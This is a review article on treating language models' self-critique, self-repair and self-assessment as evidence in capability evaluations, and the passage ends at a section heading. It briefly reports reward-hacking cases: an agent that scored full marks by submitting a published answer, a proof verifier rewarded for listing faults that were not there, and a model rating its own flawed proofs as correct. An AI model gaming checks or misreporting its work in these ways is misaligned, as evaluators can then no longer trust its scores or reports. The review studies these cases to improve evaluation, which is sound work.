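# Language models' self-critique and self-repair as evidence in capability evaluations

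## What self-critique and self-repair are, and which claims they could support

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, run to inform a decision about the system's use or its risks. A software firm might run one before it lets a model change its code, and a government institute might run one to find out whether a model could help an attacker break into a network. In an audit, an auditor reviews the tests and records behind a claim that a developer or evaluator has already made and decides whether they support it.

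Both kinds of work now deal largely with language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given. An evaluator can ask a model to say what is wrong with its answer (self-critique), fix its failed code (self-repair), or judge whether it succeeded and how sure it is (self-assessment). A reply takes little effort to get, while an expert's review may take hours, so evaluators have a practical reason to use replies as evidence. Whether a reply is good evidence depends on what the model did, what information it had at the time, and which claim the evaluator wants to support.

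### Four acts under one name

Take a small invented case. Someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes:

```
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list. The function works for lists of odd length, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. People use the word "self-correction" for at least four things the model might do next. It might notice the error, which only requires replying "this is wrong". It might explain that a list of even length has two middle values, which the function should average. It might repair the function. And it might judge whether the repair worked, by declaring the new version correct or estimating the probability that it is.

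Each of these can happen without the others. A model may say that the function is wrong only because the question "are you sure?" prompts that reply. It may wrongly blame the sorting and still produce a working function, because the second draft happens to call Python's built-in median routine. An evaluator who looks only at the final program would wrongly credit the model with finding the bug.

Measurements support this. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems, and collected their wrong solutions. Each model then had to classify its wrong solutions as correct or incorrect and, in a separate prompt, verify and fix them. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 45. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of 148 but corrected 43. Li suggests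 that some models correct errors by accident when they solve the problem again. This is a single-author preprint on models that were already old when it appeared, and the detection test covered only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution incorrect would have scored perfectly. The figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking models. The gap between Claude 3 Haiku's 10% detection rate and its 29% correction rate is harder to dismiss, because the confidence intervals are far from overlapping.

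*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) similarly divides the work into verifying, locating and correcting. It notes that if someone else points to the faulty step, the model can discard that step and everything after it, then continue from the sound steps before it, which takes no ability beyond the one it used to write the original answer. A successful correction may therefore be ordinary generation from a better starting point.

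### Where the information comes from

Self-correction is intrinsic when the model revises its answer with no information from outside itself. In the median example, the evaluator could prompt this by writing only "check your function and fix any errors". The evaluator could also give external feedback by running the function and returning "for 1, 2, 3, 4 expected 2.5, got 3", which nearly gives the model the diagnosis. Error messages, search results and a person's comments are also external feedback.

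The term "intrinsic" in this sense comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that the stopping rule in earlier studies had let in outside information. Those studies let a model revise its answer repeatedly but compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once it was right. Correct answers were therefore never revised, and accuracy could not fall. When Huang and colleagues used this procedure with GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide without the key whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell after two rounds to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The prompts asked for self-correction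 in both conditions, so the gain came from the answer key, which supplied one bit of information per round about whether the answer was right.

A revision looks impressive if the first draft was needlessly poor. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether the first attempt could use everything the correction step could. A method that searches the web only while correcting fails this test, since the model could have searched before answering. A method that runs the model's code passes, because there is nothing to run until a first draft exists. From the studies published up to May 2024, they concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, and that nobody had shown it working on general tasks when the feedback came from the prompted model itself.

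### How the practice spread

Three papers from March and April 2023 made these loops popular. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, most of which concerned style or coverage, such as dialogue and code readability. On maths the gain was 0.2 points at best, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a short lesson after each failure and read it before the next attempt, which raised the share of problems GPT-4 solved on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, from 80% to 91%. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) asked models to explain their code line by line and added test results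 where they were available. Accuracy rose by up to 12% with tests and by 2 to 3% on database queries without tests, although the model still saw the table that its query returned.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the Reflexion loop and compares its 91% score with a baseline of 67%. Shinn and colleagues reported a baseline of 80% in their own comparison, which cuts the gain from 24 percentage points to 11. Developers have since moved much of the checking into the answer itself, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes this shift towards models that catch and fix mistakes within a single output. This may be why adding a separate correction loop now helps less. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found only marginal gains from extra correction methods on models already trained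 for long reasoning.

Reflexion's coding experiments also show that the line between intrinsic and external feedback can blur. The model wrote its own unit tests, small checks that a program returns the expected output for a given input, and a real interpreter ran them. The execution was therefore external, but the expected outputs were the model's own guesses. This worked on HumanEval, where only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong. On MBPP, another collection of Python exercises, 16.3% were wrong, and the loop lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests, on 50 hard problems in the language Rust, accuracy fell to 52%, against 60% for a single plain attempt, because the model had no signal for when to stop and kept editing programs that had been right. Two years later, Tie and colleagues found the same dependence on external feedback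 in question answering. Averaged over several models, Reflexion without external tools lowered scores by about 11 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, and with tools it raised them by about 7. They used roughly 100 questions per dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction is hardly in doubt.

### What a second try is worth

A repaired program is also a second attempt, and second attempts help even when nobody learns anything in between. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most evaluators use. Generate n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

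pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. Suppose 10 of 50 programs pass. Then pass@1 = 1 − 40/50 = 20%, and pass@2 = 1 − 780/1225 = 36%. A model that repairs 16 of every 100 problems on its second attempt may thus have got nothing from the feedback, since drawing a second program blind does as well. Once researchers count the cost of the extra attempts, the advantage of repair is often small, as Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found.

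The effect grows with k, the number of samples per problem. Codex, the model in the 2021 paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

Pass@k describes a setting where a reliable test can pick the passing program out of the k. A user who receives two programs and cannot tell which one works still has a 20% chance of choosing a working one. The attempts must also be independent draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains in criticising studies that misapply the formula. A repair does not meet this condition, because the model's prompt includes the failed program. An evaluator can compare a repair loop's success rate with pass@k for the same number of attempts, but cannot put the repairs into the formula as if they were fresh samples.

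### Scoring a model's verdicts

Self-assessments need their own measures, because a model can do one part of self-assessment well and another badly. Discrimination is how well the model's scores separate its successes from its failures. The common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

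Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. About 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 70% are right. A model that succeeds on 40% of tasks and states 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, which makes it useful for forecasting how many outputs will fail, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't help in deciding which ones to check. A model that states 95% on every success and 90% on every failure has an AUROC of 1 and is more useful for sorting outputs, even though it is very overconfident, as models often are, and therefore worse for forecasting the number of failures.

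### Four claims an evaluator might want to make

The same transcript of a model criticising and fixing its own work could serve as evidence for quite different conclusions, and the error to guard against depends on which conclusion is being drawn.

An evaluator may want to claim that the model with its repair loop can do the task. That claim is about a system made up of the model, the prompts, the tools, any feedback it receives and the number of attempts it gets. The dangerous error is to credit the system with an ability when it reached the score some other way. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a capability claim only if the test makes the capability necessary for success. They audited 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks for cases where success did not require the capability. In one task, an agent that was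 supposed to discover an efficient sorting procedure received full marks for submitting a published optimum, and the record showed no sign that it had searched for one itself. Where they could compare scores with and without such a shortcut, the shortcut raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00. A language model first identified the shortcuts, and an automatic check then compared its findings with the run records, so the counts deserve some caution. Repair loops seem especially exposed to this problem because each round of feedback is another chance for the answer to leak.

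A narrower claim is that a particular output is correct. A firm that merges code on the model's own approval relies on this claim thousands of times. The more serious error is usually a false acceptance, in which the model marks a wrong output as correct. A false alarm, in which it marks a correct output as wrong, usually just wastes a reviewer's time or leads to a needless rewrite. But when a loop rewrites every output the model marks as wrong, false alarms can turn correct answers into wrong ones, as they did in the CommonSenseQA experiment.

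Risk assessments often aim to show that a model *cannot* do a task, such as finding a software flaw or completing an attack. If the evaluator gives up too early, a dangerous system could be released as safe, and someone more patient could later discover what it can do. A low score from a basic set-up would count as modest and careful evidence under the first claim, but relying on it for this purpose is careless.

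Finally, an auditor may want to establish that the model followed the rules, meaning that it stayed within its permissions, did not read the answer file and did not edit the tests. The dangerous error is missing a violation. The quality of the output is weak evidence of compliance, since a program can pass every test whether the model solved the problem or copied the answer. Compliance also doesn't establish the capability claim. Shao and colleagues point out that ordinary searching or caching can spoil the measurement without breaking any rule.

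### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

Hidden tests are used only for scoring, and the model neither sees them nor gets feedback from them. If a repaired program passes them, the system can do the task, at least in the weak sense that it has done it once, provided that the tests cover what the task requires and nothing leaked. This holds even if the model misread the error or found the fix by luck. Measuring how often the system can do the task requires more trials.

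However, the tests used for scoring have to be hidden from the model. In the Self-Debug experiments on MBPP, each problem had three unit tests. Chen, Lin and colleagues showed the model the first and kept the other two hidden for scoring. A program that only returned the right answer to the visible test would have failed the hidden ones.

A failed repair supports a much weaker conclusion, that this model did not succeed with this prompt, these tools and this many attempts. Any of those could change. Chen, Tworek and colleagues give an example HumanEval problem that Codex solves with probability 0.005 per attempt. An evaluator who drew 100 programs for it would see only failures about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power 100), even though the model can write the function.

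Small changes of prompt can matter as much as more attempts. In the experiments of *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output although they reacted to errors that came from elsewhere, but adding the word "Wait" after the faulty passage led them to correct it. The models had the ability, and the first set-up had failed to elicit it. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the previous year's negative findings and reports that intrinsic correction works if the evaluator turns off random sampling and words the prompt neutrally. Its evidence is thin, with only four models, no error bars, and much of the analysis on one dataset. Huang and colleagues had also tried three different wordings on GPT-4-Turbo without random sampling and saw accuracy drop under every one. The dispute is therefore probably not settled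 in favour of intrinsic correction. But an evaluator who wants to write that a model "cannot" correct itself still has to take the dispute seriously, because a result that might change with the wording of a prompt is weak support for a claim about every prompt.

Repeated failures are evidence that a model's success rate is low. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 200 straight failures, any p above about 1.5% would have made that outcome less than 5% likely, so the evaluator can report that the success rate under these conditions is very probably below 1.5%. If the model is given a different tool or a hint from an expert, that result no longer applies, and the evaluator needs a new set of attempts.

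### How much a verdict should move an evaluator

When hidden tests are unavailable, the model's own verdict may be the only evidence of whether its answer is correct. To learn how reliable that verdict is, an evaluator has to test it on tasks where the correct answers are known. For example, a model might attempt 200 tasks, get 80 right, and then label each of its answers "correct" or "wrong" as follows.

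| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Model says "wrong" | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The model endorses 70 of its 80 right answers (87.5%) and 90 of its 120 wrong ones (75%). The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a verdict occurs when the claim is true divided by the rate at which it occurs when the claim is false, here 0.875/0.75 = 1.17. A ratio of 1 would mean that the verdict carries no information.

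Multiplying the odds that an answer is right by the ratio gives the odds after the model judges it "correct". Before the verdict, the odds are 80 to 120, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.17 raises them to 0.78, a probability of 44%, which matches the 70 out of 160 in the table. The verdict therefore raises the probability of a right answer from 40% to 44%, and a firm that accepted every answer the model endorsed would accept more wrong answers than right ones. If the model had endorsed only 12 of the 120 wrong answers, the ratio would have been 8.75 and the probability 85%.

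The rarer verdict, "wrong", is more informative. The model labels 25% of its wrong answers "wrong" and 12.5% of its right ones (the false-alarm rate), a ratio of 2. This verdict raises the probability that an answer is wrong from 60% to 75%. Scoring the two verdicts as 1 and 0 gives an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. That single figure hides the difference between a "correct" that an evaluator can nearly ignore and a "wrong" that might justify a second look.

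An evaluator can apply the ratio to a new batch of tasks with a different success rate, which is its main advantage over the 44% alone. On easier tasks where the model gets 80% right, the same ratio would raise the probability that an endorsed answer is right to about 82%. This assumes that the model endorses right answers as often as it did on the original tasks, and wrong answers as often too, which may well not hold on harder or unfamiliar tasks. The statement "I followed the rules" is harder to use as evidence. To calculate its likelihood ratio, an evaluator must know how often the model says this after breaking the rules, and can learn that only if someone has already caught the violations by other means.

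## Measuring whether a model finds its own errors

To measure how well a model detects its own errors, an evaluator first has the model attempt tasks with known answers or hidden tests, then scores the outputs without telling the model the scores. Next, the evaluator shows the model each output and asks whether it is correct, using the same wording for right and wrong outputs. The model gets no test results or search tool at this stage. A prompt such as "find the mistake in this solution" would spoil the test by revealing that there is a mistake.

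This gives the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate, which were 25% and 12.5% in the 200-task example above. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 33% and about 7% to 22%, so 200 tasks are barely enough to show that the verdicts carry any information. Easy tasks require a much larger set, because a model that gets 95% right makes only ten errors in 200 outputs.

The share of its own errors that a model catches and its false alarm rate mean little on their own, because a model can catch every error by calling all its outputs wrong or avoid false alarms by approving them all.

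The tone of a criticism can also change how often a model gives up a right answer. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had GPT-4o criticise other models' reasoning, sometimes politely and sometimes authoritatively. The authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon right answers 14.8% more often and did not improve accuracy. This experiment did not measure self-critique, because the criticism came from a second model. But a self-critique prompt also has a tone, so an evaluator should fix its wording before the test and report it with the results.

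### From verdicts to accuracy

Suppose the evaluator now lets the model revise the 40 answers that it called wrong. It repairs 9 of the 30 that really were wrong and spoils 4 of the 10 that were right, so it moves from 80 correct answers to 85. In general,

new accuracy = A × K + (1 − A) × F

where A is the accuracy before revision, K is the share of right answers that stay right, and F is the share of wrong answers that become right. Here K is 76/80 = 0.95 and F is 9/120 = 0.075, which gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.075 = 42.5%.

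Both shares combine detection with repair. The model catches 25% of its errors and repairs 30% of those, which gives the 7.5% in the formula. It also flags 12.5% of its right answers as wrong and spoils 40% of those by changing them to wrong answers, which gives the 5% loss. The final score is therefore a poor measure of detection. If the model had called all 200 answers wrong, and had repaired and spoiled them at the same rates, it would have fixed 36, spoiled 32 and ended with 84 correct. That is only one fewer than its actual score, even though its verdicts would have been useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

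Revision raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, that is, if (1 − A) × F is larger than A × (1 − K). This holds when A is below F / (1 − K + F), which in the example is 0.075/0.125 = 60%. On easier tasks where the model starts at 80%, the same F and K would lower accuracy to 77.5%. An evaluator who tests a correction loop on hard problems could thus recommend it for routine work where it lowers accuracy.

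If K and F stayed the same in every round, 60% would also be the level to which accuracy converges. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this from the rule above. Writing U for the limit F / (1 − K + F), and subtracting U from both sides, shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by K − F. After t rounds,

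accuracy = U − (K − F)ᵗ × (U − A)

with A now standing for the accuracy at the start. In the example K − F is 0.875, so each round closes an eighth of the gap, and accuracy would reach about 49.7% after five rounds.

Yang and colleagues estimated the two shares from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds on eight models and eight datasets. They also set the starting accuracy of a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, at levels from 0% to 100%, and it moved to the same final value each time. Repeated revision therefore lowered accuracy when all the starting answers were right. However, their prompt only asked the question again and did not require the model to judge its earlier answer, so the two shares also reflect how well the model solves a problem on a second try.

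### Why the rates change between rounds

The 60% in the example is an extrapolation from the first round, which removes the errors that are easiest to fix. Suppose 20 of the 120 wrong answers are slips that the model fixes 45% of the time, and it never fixes the other 100. It repairs 9 slips in the first round and about 5 of the remaining 11 in the second, whereas a constant rate would predict 8 or 9 second-round repairs among the 115 answers that are then wrong. (The model may also repair some of the four answers it spoiled in the first round.) The right answers that survive a round tend to be those the model is least inclined to alter, so K may rise while F falls, and the true limit could be above or below 60%.

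Yang and colleagues' theory defines both shares as averages over questions, weighted by how likely the model is to be right or wrong on each question in that round. These weights change as the answers change, so the averages can shift even if the model's behaviour on every single question stays fixed. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the shares as constants, and support this with measurements on Llama3-8B-Instruct in which both stayed nearly level. In their set-up, the model saw only its latest answer in each round. If a loop shows the model its whole history of attempts, an evaluator should measure the shares again in every round.

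### The early negative results

The rule helps to explain why Huang and colleagues got such different results with and without the answer key. A loop that stops as soon as the key confirms an answer never changes a right answer, so K is 1. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − F)ᵗ × (1 − A), which approaches 100% as t grows, for any F above zero. The 200-task model would reach about 72.5% after ten rounds and approach 100% with more, without detecting any errors itself.

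Their figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo are consistent with this. With the answer key, the loop fixed about a third of the wrong answers on GSM8K and more than half on CommonSenseQA. Errors on CommonSenseQA are easier to fix because it is multiple-choice, so a model that has to try again has fewer options left. Without the key, at least 44% of the initially correct CommonSenseQA answers must have been wrong after two rounds, and the share was higher if the model also fixed some of its errors.

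Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, and his group produced two studies of GPT-4 in the same year. One, by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, examined whether models improve by criticising their own plans. Yang and colleagues cite it among the cases where accuracy fell after self-correction, though they attribute such falls to poor prompts. They cite the other, by Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, as evidence that a model judging its own answers will almost inevitably make errors. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) also cites the finding that the best models of the time could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases, and that this was a main reason they failed to correct their reasoning.

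The rule also shows what goes wrong when a study fails the fairness test from Kamoi and colleagues' 2024 survey. A needlessly weak first draft lowers A and produces many wrong answers that are easy to fix, so F looks high.

### The same error in the model's text and in a user's

A model that doesn't correct an error may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, separates these two cases by placing the same error in two positions. In the first condition, the user asks a question, and the model continues a reply of its own that already begins with a wrong answer (for example, that 1 + 1 is 3). In the second, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. If the model reaches the right answer only in the second condition, it had the knowledge to correct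 the error but failed to apply it to its own text.

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in user messages and 28.4% of the same errors in its own text would have a blind spot of 64.5%, which is the average Tsui found over 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The errors ranged from trivial slips to mistakes in multi-step maths solutions. The average was similar (62.8%) for logic and object-tracking problems. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

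Models that had learned to reason at length before answering had a small gap or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The usual collections of example answers contain almost no passages in which a writer notices a mistake and turns back, while the reasoning collections contain many. He also found a pattern in the internal activations of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that marks whether a text belongs to the user or to the model. Shifting the activations towards the "user" side made the models correct more of their own errors, which is fairly direct evidence that the position of the text had been limiting their self-correction. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of starting a new turn, because the two always change together. Other studies have examined the layout of the conversation as a separate source of leniency.

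The benchmark's main datasets consist of faulty answers, so evaluators cannot use them to measure how often a model finds errors in correct answers, which is a large gap. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, but anyone using this in practice would first have to test it on correct answers and count how many the model changes.

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find faulty steps in reasoning about sound recordings. It contains 3,872 chains of reasoning written by six models, with 23,497 steps, 41% of them wrong. Two other models labelled the steps, and people reviewed the labels. Eleven models then judged the steps and were scored on catching faulty ones while leaving correct ones alone. These eleven included the six that had written the chains, and four of those six scored lower on their own chains than on other models'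 chains. The drop was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, which were the two best open models at finding errors overall.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's judgement fails in the same places as its reasoning. This is plausible and would fit with models' tendency to write the same wrong program again. However, the comparison does not control for difficulty. A stronger model probably makes fewer crude errors, so its reasoning chains may be harder for any judge to assess. Settling this would require checking whether other models of similar skill find those chains equally hard to judge.

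Gemma-4-E4B's score in the study also depended on the prompt. The model scored 38.1 overall without worked examples in its instructions, barely above the 37.2 of random guessing, and 50.5 with them. An evaluator who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

### Evidence that models do find their errors

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* reports much more favourable results. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a maths solution, another model inserted an error, and the original model continued from the altered text without being prompted to check its work. In one example, the problem gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B identified the conflict a sentence later and recalculated. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1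 scored 96.4% on GSM8K without inserted errors and 89.3% with them. On a set of competition problems, its score fell only from 91.9% to 90.0%.

The other six models lost 61.6 percentage points on average, and the smallest, Command R7B, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. These numbers are fairly close to Tsui's, although the two studies draw opposite conclusions from them. Llama 3.3 70B still solved 43.1% of the altered problems. This can be read as a surprising ability in a model without reasoning training, or as a failure on more than half of a set that it normally solves almost completely. The first reading is right if the question is whether language models *can* catch errors in their own text, but someone who relies on them to do so would care more about the second.

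Tie and colleagues applied Chain-of-Verification, in which a model questions its own draft before rewriting it, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult question sets. The model fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. By the accuracy rule, revision at those rates would help any model whose starting accuracy is below about 84%, and a model at 40% would rise to 61.5% in one round. Across many models, the method raised scores by an average of 18.9 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 4.2 points on competition maths. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer, raised them by 22.1 and 6.7 points.

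The GPQA figures are somewhat suspect. The average score before correction was 18.6%, but GPQA usually offers four options per question, so blind guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues used that format, the plain prompt kept the models from showing what they knew, and much of the gain could come from a better second prompt. The gains on maths look more credible, but Chain-of-Verification used about two and a half times as many tokens there as the plain answer, and the main results don't compare it with using those tokens for further attempts.

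In 2024 Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues published SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a model to correct itself. Later studies generally accept that it produces correction beyond what prompting achieves, although Tsui points out that work of this kind does not establish which factors drive the improvement. A higher final score does not show whether a model learned to spot errors or to write better second drafts.

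*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to train a model to detect errors. Errors in mathematical proofs are hard to detect because there is often no final number to compare with an answer key. The team asked experts to score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a verifier model to list the faults in a proof and predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward for giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if the faults it listed were not there.

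To close the loophole, experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a "meta-verifier" on those scores. It judges whether the faults an analysis reports exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of the two ratings. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. However, the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's feedback, so the size of the improvement is uncertain without new expert ratings.

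When the team asked the model to write a proof and assess it together, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. To correct this, the team based 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on an honest assessment of it. The model now gets nothing for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 if it accurately identifies the flaws, and 1 for a correct proof with a correct assessment.

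The resulting model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Experts marked these proofs. The team reports that on problems the model did not fully solve, it typically identified the genuine faults in its own proofs. This striking result rules out the general claim that language models cannot find their own errors. However, "typically" does not specify how often this happened, and the competition scores came from a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64 times and refined them for up to 16 rounds. In a smaller test on 31 olympiad problems, the proofs that the model rated highest were better than its average proof, but the team's own verifier marked the proofs in this test.

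### Whether planted errors predict natural ones

Researchers plant errors because it takes little work and they then know exactly what is wrong. But the model that has to find a planted error usually did not make it. A model that misread a question the first time may well misread it again when it checks its answer, a problem that does not arise when someone else has moved a decimal point.

*Self-Correction Bench* offers a rough comparison between natural and planted errors. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in maths and factual questions, then presented them again as part of a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so moving errors out of the model's own text helped much less than it had with planted errors. The sample probably makes the models look worse than they are, because it excludes errors that a model notices and repairs while writing.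 Tsui treats the range as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch, and says that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

The study of altered maths solutions has the same weakness and acknowledges that its errors may be artificially easy to detect. Many contradict the problem statement, so a model can find them by rereading it. A harder and more realistic test would plant a wrong step that the model itself considered likely, or a wrong approach to the whole problem. Until someone shows that scores on planted errors track scores on natural ones, evaluators should measure the detection rate on the model's own mistakes. Planted errors remain useful for Tsui's original purpose, testing whether a model uses the knowledge it has.

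### Whether trained detection carries over

There is some evidence that the habit of correcting errors carries over from one subject to another. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, over 98% of them unrelated to maths. The model's blind spot on maths errors fell from 97% to 35% in one dataset and from 89% to 21% in another. This result comes from one small model tested on planted errors, and the training may have made the model more likely to go back over its work rather than better at recognising errors.

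Other results suggest that detection depends on narrow conditions. QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model, recovered on 66.4% of the altered GSM8K problems when it had written the opening itself and on 24.0% when another model had. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* attributes this gap to style, since the model seems to start checking itself only when the text resembles its usual reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 showed hardly any such drop. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after an error in its own text 84.3% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 11.7% with it off.

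Tie and colleagues found uneven results for models specially trained in correction. One scored 15.6 points below the baseline on GSM8K, and another, trained for maths, scored 27.6 points above it and also did better on code. But the researchers compared models from several families with a single baseline score, so part of each difference may come from the underlying model.

The false-alarm rate may carry over even less well from one kind of task to another. When Chang and Geng put social pressure on five models to change their answers, the rate of harmful changes was 2.1% on maths problems and 30.1% on questions about cause and effect. In the 200-task example, a model that spoiled 30% of its right answers would lose 24 per round and repair 9. A firm that measured its model on maths and then used it to review causal claims in reports would need a new set of marked outputs from that work before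 trusting either rate.

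## Comparing self-repair with fresh attempts at the same cost

If repair raises a model's score on 100 tasks from 60% to 75%, some of the 15 points may come simply from having a second attempt. Suppose that, for the same money, writing new programs from scratch would have solved 12 of the 40 failed tasks. Repair then solved only 3 more tasks than fresh attempts would have. If new programs would have solved 18, repair was the worse use of the money. The score before repair is 60% in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to know what repair is worth has to compare it with fresh attempts at the same cost.

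A large gain from repair can be a sign of a poor first attempt. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran Qwen3 32B on HumanEval with its reasoning mode off and on. With the mode off, the model solved 87.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and repair added 4.9 points. With the mode on, reasoning text got mixed into the code and caused syntax errors, so the first score was only 75.0%. Repair then added 14.0 points, but the final score was 89.0%, still lower than the 92.7% reached with the mode off.

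*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over several repair rounds, while models without reasoning training soon levelled off. Scores also rise as a model draws more fresh programs, so the steady improvement alone doesn't show that the reasoning models made better use of the feedback.

### Matching programs, tokens or money

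The simplest way to match budgets is to count programs. If a model writes n_p first programs and then n_fr repairs of each, the total is

k = n_p + n_p × n_fr

and the evaluator compares the loop's success rate with pass@k for fresh programs.

Counting only the number of programs favours repair, because it leaves out the text in which the model explains what went wrong. Suppose a program takes 300 tokens, and a repair takes 450 because it includes an explanation. Ten first programs and ten repairs make 20 programs, but they use 7,500 tokens, enough for 25 fresh programs. The fair comparison is therefore with pass@25.

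Tokens can be counted in several ways too. A repair prompt includes the failed program and the error message, so it has more input tokens than a fresh attempt, and providers charge for input as well as output. Reasoning models also write long hidden passages before they answer. Arimbur's count for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 162,000 tokens without these passages and about 994,000 with them. An evaluator should state what the budget includes and check that the conclusion holds when tokens are counted differently.

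*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how to compare methods at equal token counts without running a new baseline for each one. The model writes 16 independent answers to each maths question. Mirzaei repeatedly draws some of these at random and takes the most common answer, which produces a curve of accuracy against tokens. He then reads off the accuracy at the exact number of tokens each tested method uses. For example, Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism needs seven calls to the model, and the curve gives the accuracy of using the same number of tokens on fresh answers.

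One study tested seven methods on open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. No method reliably beat fresh sampling. In all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, it scored lower than with fresh sampling, although many of the differences were too small to be reliable. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than fresh sampling.

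Reflexion in its original form retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. Mirzaei's smallest model judged every answer right, so it never retried, and its "Reflexion" result came from a single attempt. An evaluator should log how often the repair step happens. However, Mirzaei's models were small and got no external feedback, so the results are weak evidence about a model that receives a real error message from a failed program.

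### The first large comparison
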